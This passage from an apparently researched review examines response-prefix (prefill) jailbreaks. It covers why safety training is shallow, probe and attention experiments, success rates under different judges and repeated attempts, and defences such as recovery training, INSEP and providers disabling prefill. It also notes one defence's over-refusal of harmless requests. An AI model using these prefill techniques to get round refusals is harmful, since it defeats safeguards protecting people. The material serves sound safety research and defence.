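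*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why training on whole refusals changes only the beginning. Training raises the probability $p$ of the correct next token by increasing that token's score, and the increase is proportional to $1-p$. At the start of a refusal, a base model may give the correct token a probability of 0.2, so $1-p$ is 0.8. A few words in, the text is recognizably a refusal, and the next token is easier to predict. If the base model gives that token a probability of 0.95, then $1-p$ is 0.05, and training changes its score very little.

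Lyu and colleagues prove that training must then be shallow, but the proof assumes that these probabilities come close to 1. When they tested two Llama base models on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5. They treat this as a softer version of their assumption, which is reasonable, though the proof does not strictly cover it. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that early tokens receive training signal from many terms of the loss because they affect every later prediction, while a late token receives it only from its own term.

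Lyu and colleagues also inserted short harmful passages into the middle of refusals. Two safety-tuned models, one from Meta and one from Google, then wrote harmful answers more than 75% of the time, even after many tokens of refusing. Shallow alignment predicts this result, since a model whose training affects only its opening should behave like a base model everywhere else, though Lyu and colleagues see it as a failure that goes beyond shallow alignment. Better evidence for their view comes from a model they trained to recover from harmful openings. It resisted those openings well but gave way more often when the harmful passage came later, so training that covers one position does not fully protect the others.

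### Inside the model

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, independent researcher Kwon (2026) studied what happens inside a model when a prefix prevents a refusal. The study used four safety-tuned models from three families, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and added models of 7 and 14 billion for some tests. Most of the main experiments used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public list. The prefix was a few words of agreement, and a reply counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list.

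To read the model's internal state, Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that scores a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). Kwon's probe scored the activations at the last token of the request from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

| Model | Parameters | Refusal rate without prefix | Refusal rate with prefix | Mean harm score where the model complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
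| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 100% | 3% | 0.975 |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 63% | 0% | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 98% | 5% | 0.981 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 100% | 0% | 0.907 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 98% | 24% | not reported |
| Phi-3-medium | 14 billion | 100% | 15% | 0.96 |

On the smallest Qwen model, harmless requests scored an average of 0.055, and harmful requests that the model refused without a prefix scored an average of 0.966. The requests that it answered with a prefix scored just as high, so the model did not answer them on the mistaken basis that they seemed harmless.

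As Kwon points out, the prefix could not have changed this signal, because the model processes the request before it reaches the reply, and nothing in the reply can alter those earlier activations. The scores do show that the model answered despite a strong signal of harm. The signal still had some influence. With a weaker prefix, which led to 41 refusals and 29 answers across 70 requests, the requests with higher harm scores were somewhat more likely to be refused. When one refused request and one answered request were picked at random, the refused one had the higher score between 63% and 72% of the time.

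Kwon also read a sample of the outputs, because a reply without a stock refusal phrase may still be useless. Of 50 prefilled replies from the smallest Qwen model, 48 were not refusals, and 45 of those 48 contained coherent harmful material.

#### Where in the reply the prefix takes hold

Kwon next tried to bring refusals back by adding the harm signal to the activations at chosen positions in the reply. These positions fell within a 22-token window, which covered the prefix and the 18 tokens after it.

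| Where Kwon added the signal of harm | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| First token after the prefix's onset only | 9% |
| First half of the window | 42% |
| Whole window | 41% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |

The "first half" in the paper's title is therefore about 11 tokens, not half of a full answer. In a follow-up, Kwon added the signal only to the tokens the model had generated, not to the prefix, and refusals stayed at 3% or below. So the intervention works only if it includes the prefix's own tokens.

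Changing a model's activations can disrupt its output for reasons unrelated to harm, so Kwon ran controls. In a similar test, adding the signal of harm restored 48% of refusals, while random changes of the same size restored 14% on average, so some of the effect comes from disruption alone. Overwriting the activations at the start of the reply with those from harmful requests had a larger effect, restoring every refusal, but overwriting them with those from harmless requests did the same, so Kwon kept only the smaller effect.

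A second intervention gave more robust results. Kwon recorded the model's internal state while it refused and while it complied, averaged the difference over 260 requests, and added that difference to the model's state during the early part of its replies to 100 other requests. Refusals rose from almost none to 74%. Random changes of the same size produced no refusals, and the model refused harmless requests only slightly more often than before (18%, up from 12%). The method also restored refusals in Phi-3-mini, at a rate of 69%.

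#### The base-model control

These experiments show where the effect occurs but not how it works. The prefix might suppress some mechanism that safety training created, or the model might simply be continuing the text it was given.

Kwon separated the two by blocking some of the model's attention, the mechanism that lets each new token draw on earlier ones. Blocking attention to the prefix early in the reply raised the smallest Qwen model's refusal rate from 3% to 24% and cut the share of replies with harmful content from 51% to 18%. The refusal rate was 1% when Kwon blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the request, and 4% when Kwon blocked attention to the prefix later in the reply.

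Kwon then repeated the experiment on the base version of the model, which has no safety training for a prefix to suppress. Blocking attention to the prefix cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking attention elsewhere left it at 64%. In the base version of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen, harmful content fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% in the control. Base models therefore depend on the prefix in the same way as safety-trained ones, which suggests that most of the prefix's effect comes from ordinary text continuation.

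Safety training does add a small pull toward refusal. When the block made the compliant continuation less likely, about 24% of the lost probability in the safety-tuned model went to words that begin a refusal, compared with 3% in the base model. Kwon could not determine whether this pull is a mechanism that the prefix had been suppressing or just what the tuned model falls back on when the compliant continuation fails.

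### Text continuation and gaps in training

The base-model control fits half of Wei and colleagues' explanation very well, namely that pretraining makes an abrupt reversal unlikely. That alone can keep a harmful reply going. The other half, a conflict between training aims, isn't needed, since a base model hasn't been trained to refuse and still follows the prefix.

The control doesn't count against shallow alignment or Lee and colleagues' suggestion, because they answer a different question. Continuation explains what keeps the reply on course, and the gap in training explains why no refusal interrupts it. Safety training mostly never reached this part of the reply, but it can be extended. Qi and colleagues did so with refusals that start after a harmful opening, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to write out an assessment and a decision before it answers. When *ShallowDefend* repeated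 the token-by-token comparison, the divergence was spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision instead of being concentrated in the first few tokens.

If a prefix prevents refusals mainly because the model continues the text it is given, agreement itself should not be essential, and another of Kwon's controls supports this. Kwon started replies to the same harmful requests with harmless words that changed the subject without agreeing to anything, such as an announcement of a fun fact, and the model refused at most 7% of the time. One opening agreed but promised a poem, and none of the replies that followed it contained harmful instructions, compared with 47% under the ordinary prefix. Almost any opening that makes a refusal read oddly can prevent one, but what the model writes instead depends on what the opening introduces. A low refusal rate therefore does not guarantee a high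 yield of usable data.

It also helps explain why GPT-4 still refused 91% of requests after the greeting in Wei and colleagues' experiment, since a refusal can naturally follow "hello". The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different models and put the words in different places.

### How far the account extends

Kwon is unusually open about the study's failures and lists many controls, along with the claims they overturned. But Kwon worked alone and on small models, and ran the full set of internal experiments on only two of them, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. Kwon also found that the prefix was weaker on the two largest models. Two models from different families can't establish a trend with size, particularly as the prefix worked more often on the 14-billion-parameter model than on the 7-billion one.

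The internal results were also less clear at seven billion parameters. Blocking attention to the prefix removed the harmful content from the safety-tuned Qwen's replies but did not restore refusals. The refusal rate was 20% with the block and 24% without it. Kwon's explanation is that models differ in their default behavior once the prefix no longer influences them. That may be right, but the explanation would fit whether or not refusals returned.

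Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested larger and newer models in *Any-Depth Alignment*. They started replies with text from a model they fine-tuned to be harmful. After 25 tokens of this text, refusal rates on AdvBench fell from nearly 100% to below 10% for several models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly, to below 25% after 100 tokens. These prefixes contained harmful material, so the results don't show how such models respond to a few agreeable words.

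A further experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the idea that refusal is tied to the start of a turn. When they inserted the marker that opens the model's turn into the middle of a harmful reply, many of the models began to refuse. Claude Sonnet 4 did so more than 95% of the time, even 500 tokens into the reply. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training in which refusals always come right after that marker. A probe of the activations at the inserted marker also distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy, so the activations of larger models also contain a clear signal of harm while the models comply.

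Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found the same separation between representing harm and acting on it in five families of models. One kind of jailbreak they studied suppressed the signal associated with refusal but left the harm signal in place, another did the opposite, and a third, which disguised the request as computer code, suppressed both. Once the model was writing its harmful answer, the harm signal returned in all three cases, though only moderately in the third. In the first two, the refusal signal also returned strongly, but the model kept writing. Chua and colleagues conclude that it came too late to change the reply's direction. This is what the continuation account would suggest, although these attacks worked entirely through the request and none used a response prefix.

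Researchers disagree most clearly about whether refusal has a compact location inside the model. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that places text just after the user's turn, much as a response prefix does. In two seven-billion-parameter chat models, they identified a few attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) and sorted them into "safety heads" and "continuation heads". Amplifying three safety heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat cut the attack's success rate on AdvBench from 16.0% to 4.4%, while amplifying three continuation heads instead raised it to 64.2%.

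Kwon removed each of the 336 heads in the smallest Qwen model, one at a time, and refusals never dropped. The two findings may be compatible. Kwon tested whether a model facing a plain harmful request can refuse without a given head, while Deng and colleagues amplified heads during an attack, when refusal and compliance were already more evenly matched. Amplifying a head could change the outcome there even if the head isn't necessary for refusal. The two studies also used different models, and Deng and colleagues judged success from replies of at most 32 tokens, which is short for deciding whether the model has actually given a harmful answer.

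*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) is harder to reconcile with Kwon's account of a widely distributed mechanism. The paper found one activation pattern in each chat model whose removal from every layer and position largely disabled refusal. Adding the pattern made models refuse harmless instructions. Kwon looked for a single pattern that would separate refused from answered requests under the weaker prefix. The best one ordered pairs of refused and answered requests correctly 73% of the time, against about 85% for a probe that could combine many patterns, but that gap is imprecise because it is based on only 70 requests. Kwon also tried to control refusal through a single pattern, but mostly by adding it instead of removing it, so the results do not directly contradict the 2024 paper. Removing one pattern may be enough to disable refusal even if the decision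 to refuse depends on many. Kwon did not examine individual neurons, so a compact mechanism could still exist there.

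## How far the prefix lowers refusal rates

Lee and colleagues measured refusal rates on samples of 10,000 outputs from Gemma, the small Google model that wrote HarmAug's instructions. We can use these rates to estimate how many attempts a dataset of 100,000 instructions would take. If a share $p$ of attempts avoids a refusal, collecting $n$ instructions takes about $n/p$ attempts.

| Condition | Outputs without a refusal | Attempts for 100,000 such outputs |
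|---|---|---|
| Response prefix | 96.81% | about 103,000 |
| No prefix | 13.02% | about 768,000 |
| Request-side prefix | 10.42% | about 960,000 |

The response prefix cuts the refusal rate by a factor of about seven. The samples are large enough that the sampling error on each rate is under one percentage point, so even the small gap between the last two rows is unlikely to be chance. Telling Gemma to begin with agreement seems to have made it slightly more likely to refuse, at least with the wording Lee and colleagues used.

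The factor of seven applies only to Gemma. A model that already complied half the time could gain at most a factor of two, while a model that refused every plain request would never fill a dataset without a prefix. The factor also compares numbers of attempts rather than computing time, and a failed attempt usually takes less computing time than a successful one because software can discard a refusal after its first few words.

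Lee and colleagues compared only the counts, so we can only infer whether the instructions that Gemma writes without a prefix are also milder. There is some reason to expect that they are. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) put the same 100 harmful requests to Llama-2 chat models many times and found that the chance of a harmful answer varied by request and was close to zero for some. If Gemma behaves similarly, most of what it writes without a prefix comes from the attempts whose examples were least likely to trigger a refusal.

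Suppose that half of all attempts lead toward mild instructions and half toward severe ones. Without a prefix, the model completes 24% of the mild ones and 2% of the severe ones. The overall rate is then 13%, as with Gemma, but 92% of the results are mild. If a prefix raises the two rates to 98% and 96%, the overall rate is 97% and the results are split almost evenly. The prefix then reduces the attempts needed per completion by a factor of about 4 for mild instructions and 48 for severe ones, although the overall factor is only about 7. The real difference could be much smaller, since a prefilled model can also write something tame, as Gemma did with its story about AI regulation. Scoring both sets of results with the teacher guard would show how much they differ in severity.

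### Non-refusal and harm

Lee and colleagues measured all of these rates with a pattern matcher from earlier jailbreak research, which searches each output for typical refusal phrases. An output that contains none of them counts as a success, even if it is harmless, irrelevant or nonsense. The share of Gemma's outputs that actually contained harmful instructions could therefore be well below 96.81%.

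Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, compared this matcher with the majority view of three experts on 300 pairs of requests and answers. The two agreed on only 56.0% of the pairs. The matcher missed 9.1% of the harmful answers and wrongly counted 122 of the 190 other answers (64.2%) as successful attacks. Up to 100 of those 122 errors could come from the 100 harmless pairs that Chao and colleagues had added as a check, since a proper answer to a harmless question contains no refusal. The matcher therefore misjudged at least 22 of the 90 failed attacks, or about a quarter.

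*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) found that a keyword judge agreed with human experts 62.0% of the time, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4. Each missed 13.2% of the harmful answers, but the keyword judge wrongly counted 53.2% of the other answers as successful jailbreaks, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4.

Phrase matching does much better when it only has to recognise refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), it matched human refusal labels on 90.0% of the answers to a standard set of test requests, compared with 96.3% for the WildGuard model. So the word list works fairly well, and most of the problem comes from treating every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful.

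A model can also fail to do what was asked without using any stock phrase. In *CompOrca*, Glass and Miron (2026) labelled 4.2 million examples from a public collection of instructions and answers. The matcher's phrase list caught only 6.3% of the answers they labelled noncompliant. This figure shouldn't be applied to jailbreaks, because their category is much broader than refusal of harmful requests and includes replies that a passage does not contain the answer to a question.

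If a judge's error rates were the same everywhere, a researcher could correct for them. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation between the true share of harmful answers, $\alpha$, and the share that a judge reports on average:

$$\text{reported share} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge labels harmful, and FPR is the share of other answers that it labels harmful. In Chao and colleagues' test, the matcher had a TPR of 0.909 and an FPR of 0.642. With those rates, the reported share of harmful answers must lie between 64.2% and 90.9%, whatever the true share. Gemma's 13.02% and 96.81% are outside that range, so the matcher's error rates must have been different on Gemma's outputs.

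Error rates change this much because they depend on what a model writes when it doesn't comply. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied the matcher to 1,040 answers that two Llama models gave under a fairly weak attack. A human annotator labelled only 48 of them harmful. The matcher found 41 of these but also counted 27 harmless answers as successes. Those 27 were fewer than 3% of the harmless answers, but they made up about 40% of the matcher's successes because so few answers were harmful. Calculating the true rate for Gemma would require labelling a sample of its outputs by hand.

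This matters much less for HarmAug than for someone who uses a prefix to make a model write harmful answers, because HarmAug's teacher guard labels every item afterwards.

### The same answers under different judges

HarmAug's 97% is a poor guide to how often a prefix produces a harmful answer. Gemma had to write a harmful request, which is probably easier to get from a model than a harmful answer. Chae and colleagues tested a fixed prefix on the harder task, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the share of answers that each of two judges rated harmful, alongside the rates for plain requests.

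| Set of requests | StrongREJECT, no prefix | StrongREJECT, fixed prefix | GPT-4o, no prefix | GPT-4o, fixed prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 0% | 28.0% | 0% | 71.0% |
| HarmBench | 0.9% | 12.5% | 3.8% | 60.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 3.0% | 33.1% | 3.0% | 68.0% |
| AdvBench | 0.8% | 27.1% | 0.6% | 74.2% |

The prefix has a large effect by both judges' ratings. Averaged over the four sets, it raises the share of harmful answers from about 1% to 25% according to StrongREJECT and from about 2% to 68% according to GPT-4o. These ratings give different estimates of how much usable text the prefix produces. At these rates, collecting 10,000 harmful answers would take about 40,000 attempts by StrongREJECT's ratings and about 15,000 by GPT-4o's.

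Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, set out StrongREJECT's published scoring formula, which helps to explain its lower rates:

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ rate the answer's specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5. A fluent answer with almost no detail might get 1 for specificity and 4 for convincingness, for a score of 0.375. The pattern matcher would count this answer as a success, but Nguyen and colleagues would not, because they require a score above 0.5. An answer that offers only ethical alternatives or general harmless information also gets no credit under the grading notes in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024).

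Nguyen and colleagues applied keyword matching and these scoring instructions to eight attacks on three models. The average success rate was 68.3% under keyword matching and 26.8% when a Qwen model judged the answers by the StrongREJECT criteria. The gap was largest for an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, which succeeded 96.0% of the time under keyword matching and 2.7% under StrongREJECT. In 31 of 50 selected answers, one model had treated the request as a translation exercise and only translated it back into English, so the answers contained no refusal.

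The judge with the lowest number is not always the most careful. A third judge in the same study, a trained classifier, scored the translation attack at 62.7% but scored another attack at zero, compared with 37.3% under the StrongREJECT criteria. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong. Only human labels can show that, and people also have to decide what counts as a success. Wan and colleagues counted a fake news story as a success only if it had a plausible harmful consequence, but for weapons or hacking they counted any answer that gave steps, even if the steps would not work.

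The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of judge. When Wan and colleagues counted every answer that one judge rated 3 or higher on a scale from 1 to 5 as a success, the attack succeeded 4.6% of the time. Counting only answers rated 5 lowered the success rate to 1.3% for the same set of ratings.

### One attempt or many

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 open-weight models, including much newer and larger ones than Gemma-1.1 and Llama-3.1, which both date from 2024. Their main test used 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried 23 kinds of prefix in five versions each, or 115 attempts per request. An attempt counted as a success only if two guard models both classified the answer as harmful and one of them also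 rated it at least 4 out of 5 for how much it helped with the harmful task.

On six recent models, a generic statement of agreement succeeded for 19.6% of requests on average. When a request counted as a success if any of the 115 attempts worked, the rate approached 100% on nearly all six models and reached 75% on the most resistant one. The higher figures measure how many requests eventually get a harmful answer, but someone building a dataset with one fixed prefix needs to know how many attempts produce one.

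Repeated attempts can make a weak method look almost perfect. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a method that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. With 115 attempts, a method that works 4% of the time has a 99% chance of at least one success, though 96% of its output is still useless. Real attempts are not independent and some requests are harder than others, so the yield can't be calculated from a pooled rate with this formula. In the most extreme case, every request succeeds exactly once in 115 attempts, which gives a pooled rate of 100% and a yield under 1%.

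The 19.6% success rate is higher than a single prefix would achieve, because Struppek and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of the five versions of the prefix worked. The average success rate per attempt must lie between 3.9%, if only one version worked for each successful request, and 19.6%, if all five did. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, it would be about 4%.

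*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reported a considerably higher average success rate, 49.6% across five models, when replies started with 5 to 25 tokens of an affirmative answer. The models, requests, prefixes and judges all differed from those of Struppek and colleagues, so the gap between the averages has no single explanation. A builder can't expect either rate from a new model and would do better to run a small trial.

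Pooling also raises the success rate of plain requests. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak and found no harmful answers by the StrongREJECT criteria. When they collected 100 answers to each request, half of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. To account for this effect, Struppek and colleagues made 115 attempts per request without a prefix, and one recent model, DeepSeek-R1, gave a harmful answer to 83% of requests at least once. The benefit of the prefix is therefore the pooled success rate with it minus the pooled rate without it, which can be much smaller than the first rate alone.

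The pooled rate is still the right one for some purposes. It shows how a model holds up against a determined attacker, who needs only one useful answer. It also matters to a dataset builder who wants a harmful answer to every request and can make many attempts. But that builder needs a very accurate judge, because false successes accumulate too. If a judge wrongly passes 2% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has a 90% chance of passing at least one of 115 harmless answers to the same request. Requiring two judges to agree, as Struppek and colleagues did, reduces this risk unless both make the same mistakes.

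Larger models were no safer by the pooled measure. In most families that came in several sizes, Struppek and colleagues found similar success rates at every size, and in one Qwen family the larger models were more vulnerable. They suggest that training data and alignment matter more than the number of parameters. This fits the explanation that safety training leaves out replies that begin with agreement, since adding parameters does not supply the missing examples. But when success rates are already close to 100%, they can't differ much between models. A large model might resist most single prefixes better than a small one and still fail at least once in 115 attempts, so these results do not show how size affects the yield of one prefix.

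### What can follow an agreement

After a prefix, a model may still refuse a sentence or two later, or it may stop early, which Chae and colleagues describe as a common problem with prefilling. Pattern matching handles late refusals badly. Checking only the opening of a reply misses them, while searching the whole reply finds them but can also discard a harmful answer because it contains a disclaimer.

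Some replies don't refuse outright but withhold what the request asked for. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives written rules for classifying these replies, which a language model applied in place of a keyword matcher. A reply counts as a refusal if it only hedges, or if it stays on the subject but leaves out the harmful specifics. A reply that opens with a disclaimer and then gives the harmful content counts as compliance. Without such rules, someone building a guard model might label general background information as harmful and train the model to block it.

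The loss of detail varies between models. Struppek and colleagues compared prefilled answers with answers from abliterated models, open-weight models whose weights or activations have been edited to remove refusals. For each request, they took the most helpful answer from each source and used GPT-5.2 to judge which was clearer, more complete and deeper. The abliterated version's answer was judged better 85.8% and 92.2% of the time for two recent Qwen models, but the prefilled answer was judged better 86.9% of the time for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They call this comparison preliminary and did not check whether the answers were correct.

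When Struppek and colleagues placed the prefix at the start of the reasoning, several reasoning models wrote detailed harmful content there and then refused in the final answer. The researchers count these cases as successful attacks, which makes sense because anyone who runs such a model can read its reasoning. In a dataset, however, a single "harmful" label on such a record would also cover the refusal, so the builder has to label the reasoning and the final answer separately.

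## How developers have made the prefix less effective

A response prefix works largely because safety training rarely covers replies that begin with agreement. Developers can add training that covers them. A company that runs its own models can also stop accepting prefixes, or check each request before the model answers it.

### Training a model to recover

The bookshop's assistant gives away the ending after "Certainly. In the last chapter," because it has never learned to refuse from that point. The bookshop could write training examples in which the reply starts with those words and then refuses: "Certainly. In the last chapter, I'm sorry, but I can't reveal the ending." Qi and colleagues wrote examples like this for harmful requests. Ordinary training data contain hardly any such replies because they are barely coherent.

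Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each with a harmful instruction $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. Their training minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The first term takes the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer as given and makes the refusal more likely to come next. It doesn't count the harmful tokens themselves, so the model doesn't learn to write them. Half the time $k$ is 0, which makes the example an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless instructions $x'$ with the answers $y'$ that the model gave before this training, to keep its normal behaviour in place. With $\alpha$ set to 0.2, each update used 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones. Ten passes through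 the 256 examples come to only 160 updates.

Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already safety-tuned, on their 330 harmful instructions. They started each reply with the opening tokens of a harmful answer. GPT-4 rated the results from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

| Tokens of harmful answer supplied | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
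| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The test used different instructions from the training examples and took its openings from a different model's answers, so the model didn't just memorise those examples. But the longest test opening was 40 tokens, well within the range covered in training. Lyu and colleagues' recovery-trained model failed more often when the harmful passage came later. Qi and colleagues measured only harmful answers, so it is unclear whether recovery training would work equally well against the harmful requests that HarmAug collects.

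The training also helped against attacks that use no prefix, though less completely. One such attack samples many replies under different settings and keeps the most harmful. Its success rate fell from 54.9% of the instructions before the training to 11.3% after.

The extra refusal training reduced usefulness only slightly. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. However, AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness and isn't designed to detect needless refusals, which are the more likely side effect of this training.

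Developers also need some harmful answers to build this defence, even though the defence makes such answers harder to obtain. Qi and colleagues used 256, very few compared with the datasets used for guard models. They got these answers by fine-tuning a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat until it stopped refusing, then having it answer the instructions. The original model wrote the refusals.

### Training on agreeing openings

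Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, avoid that requirement. Their main target is abliteration, which finds the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests and edits the weights to remove it. INSEP trains a model so that this difference nearly disappears while its behaviour stays much the same. Its loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_d\,\frac{d}{d_0} + \lambda_r R + \lambda_c C + \lambda_p P, \qquad P = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(r \mid x, a)\big]$$

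Here $d$ measures how far apart the two kinds of request are along the direction an attacker would remove, and $d_0$ is its value before training. $R$ preserves the model's refusals, $C$ preserves its answers to harmless requests, and the weights $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms. $P$, the term for prefixes, is the same as the first term of Qi and colleagues' objective, except that an agreeing opening $a$ replaces the harmful text. The software draws a new opening from a pool of 86 for every request at every step, so learning to refuse after one particular phrase isn't enough. The model wrote the refusal $r$ before the training. This part of the method therefore needs harmful requests but no harmful answers.

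Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP on eight safety-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using prefixes that had not appeared in training. A classifier scored each answer for harm from 0 to 1. With a prefix, the average score was 0.339 for the models as released and 0.036 after INSEP. These averages can't be compared with Qi and colleagues' success rates, but the first shows that the released models, which include Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, still had the weakness.

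INSEP changes several things at once, so Brugere and colleagues retrained one model, Qwen2.5-7B, without the prefix term. They also added the term to ReFAT, an earlier defence that trains a model to keep refusing after an attacker removes the refusal direction. ART, a similar defence, already trains on harmful prefixes.

| Defence on Qwen2.5-7B | Harm score under a prefix, without training on openings | With training on openings |
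|---|---|---|
| None | 0.101 | |
| INSEP | 0.062 | 0.022 |
| ReFAT | 0.532 | 0.199 |
| ART | | 0.302 |

About half of INSEP's improvement on this model came from the rest of the method. The prefix term also helped against abliteration. Removing it raised the harm score under the basic form of that attack from 0.052 to 0.270.

More surprisingly, ReFAT and ART both left the model more open to prefixes than it had been with no defence, even when their training included openings of this kind. More safety training therefore doesn't always make a model better at resisting prefixes, and a defence against one attack can make the model more vulnerable to another.

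Latent adversarial training, which trains a model to stay safe while an adversary disturbs its activations, scored lower than INSEP under a prefix, averaging 0.003. On the smallest Llama model, however, it achieved this partly by refusing more than 85% of harmless requests that looked a little dangerous. INSEP raised refusals of such requests only from 5.1% to 6.4% on Qwen2.5-7B, though they reached about 22% on Phi-4. Brugere and colleagues ran the competing methods at their published default settings, and most of those methods were not designed to resist prefixes, so the ranking is better evidence of how INSEP balances safety against needless refusals than of the best each method could do.

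Other recent defences, such as *ShallowDefend*, intervene while the model writes. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the marker that opens the model's turn suggests that a service could, without retraining the model, insert the marker into a reply from time to time and stop the reply if a refusal follows.

### Services that stop accepting prefixes

A company that runs a model on its own computers can prevent customers from writing any of the model's reply. The model then always begins the reply itself, and safety training has the most effect at the start of a reply.

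Anthropic used to encourage customers to write the prefix. It promised "increased steerability" in *Prefill Claude's response*, a page from the time of Claude 2.1. Qi and colleagues warned in June 2024 that people could exploit the same feature for jailbreaks. A later version of Anthropic's page, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended prefixes for producing data in a fixed format, skipping introductory remarks and keeping Claude in character during role-play. Even then, Anthropic did not support the feature when Claude used extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

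Anthropic stopped supporting prefixes in its new models in early 2026. According to its *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, does not accept them. A week earlier, the company had finished testing structured outputs, which make replies follow a set format and so replace one of the main uses of prefixes. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the service returns an error if a customer prefills the last reply on any model from Claude 4.6 onward. Customers can still supply the model's earlier replies in a conversation, and older models still accept prefixes.

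The reason Anthropic gives there is that its models are now capable enough, and follow instructions well enough, to make most uses of prefixes unnecessary. It doesn't mention jailbreaks, but it lists getting around "unnecessary refusals" among the former uses, and advises customers to write clear requests instead because newer models refuse more appropriately. This shows that Anthropic knew customers used prefixes against refusals, but not that it removed the feature for safety.

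Buying access to Claude through another company may not avoid the limit. In the Databricks forum thread *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, cormierjohn reported the same error when using Claude Opus 4.7 through Databricks. This is one user's report, but according to the error message, the limit comes from the model, not the customer's account. Anthropic's rule covers only Claude, so people using another developer's model have to check what that developer's service currently accepts.

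Customers can still put agreeable words in the request, but the model can then refuse, as Gemma usually did.

### Checking the request

A response prefix $a$ cannot change whether a classifier blocks a request $x$ if the classifier reads only the request and blocks it when its score $g(x)$ exceeds a threshold, just as the prefix could not affect Kwon's probe.

Suppose a classifier blocks 90% of harmful requests, and the model answers 2% of the rest without a prefix and 70% with one. The prefix then raises the share of all harmful requests that get an answer from 0.2% to 7%. This still helps the attacker, but even a perfect prefix could not raise the share above 10%.

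At that level of blocking, collecting 100,000 instructions with a prefix that works as well as HarmAug's would take a little over a million attempts, and the classifier would flag about 930,000 of them. The provider would probably notice. Brugere and colleagues point out that a company that hosts a model can combine input filters with rate limits, monitoring and the power to withdraw access. HarmAug's request would also be easy to catch because it openly asks for harmful instructions.

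Words placed in a reply can mislead a classifier that reads it, as Feng and colleagues' test with refusal sentences showed. Request classifiers avoid this problem, but they miss some harmful requests, especially disguised ones. If a service uses both kinds, as in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, an attack has to get past both.

In August 2026, Anthropic began testing a feature that lets some business customers screen their staff's prompts with their own security server. The server allows or rejects each prompt before the model starts on it, so nothing in the reply can influence the decision.

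### Models that run on the user's own computer

Someone who has a model's weights can get around all of these measures. They can always add a prefix, because their own software builds the token sequence, and no classifier runs unless they install one. Only the training remains in place, because it is part of the weights, but further training can undo it.

Qi and colleagues found that their recovery-trained model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, though in several cases less so than the original model. Brugere and colleagues left harmful fine-tuning out of their main comparison but tried it on the smallest Llama model. After 100 steps, the harm score was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 with no defence. Four of the other six defences had higher harm scores than the undefended model, and the remaining two were at most a few hundredths lower.

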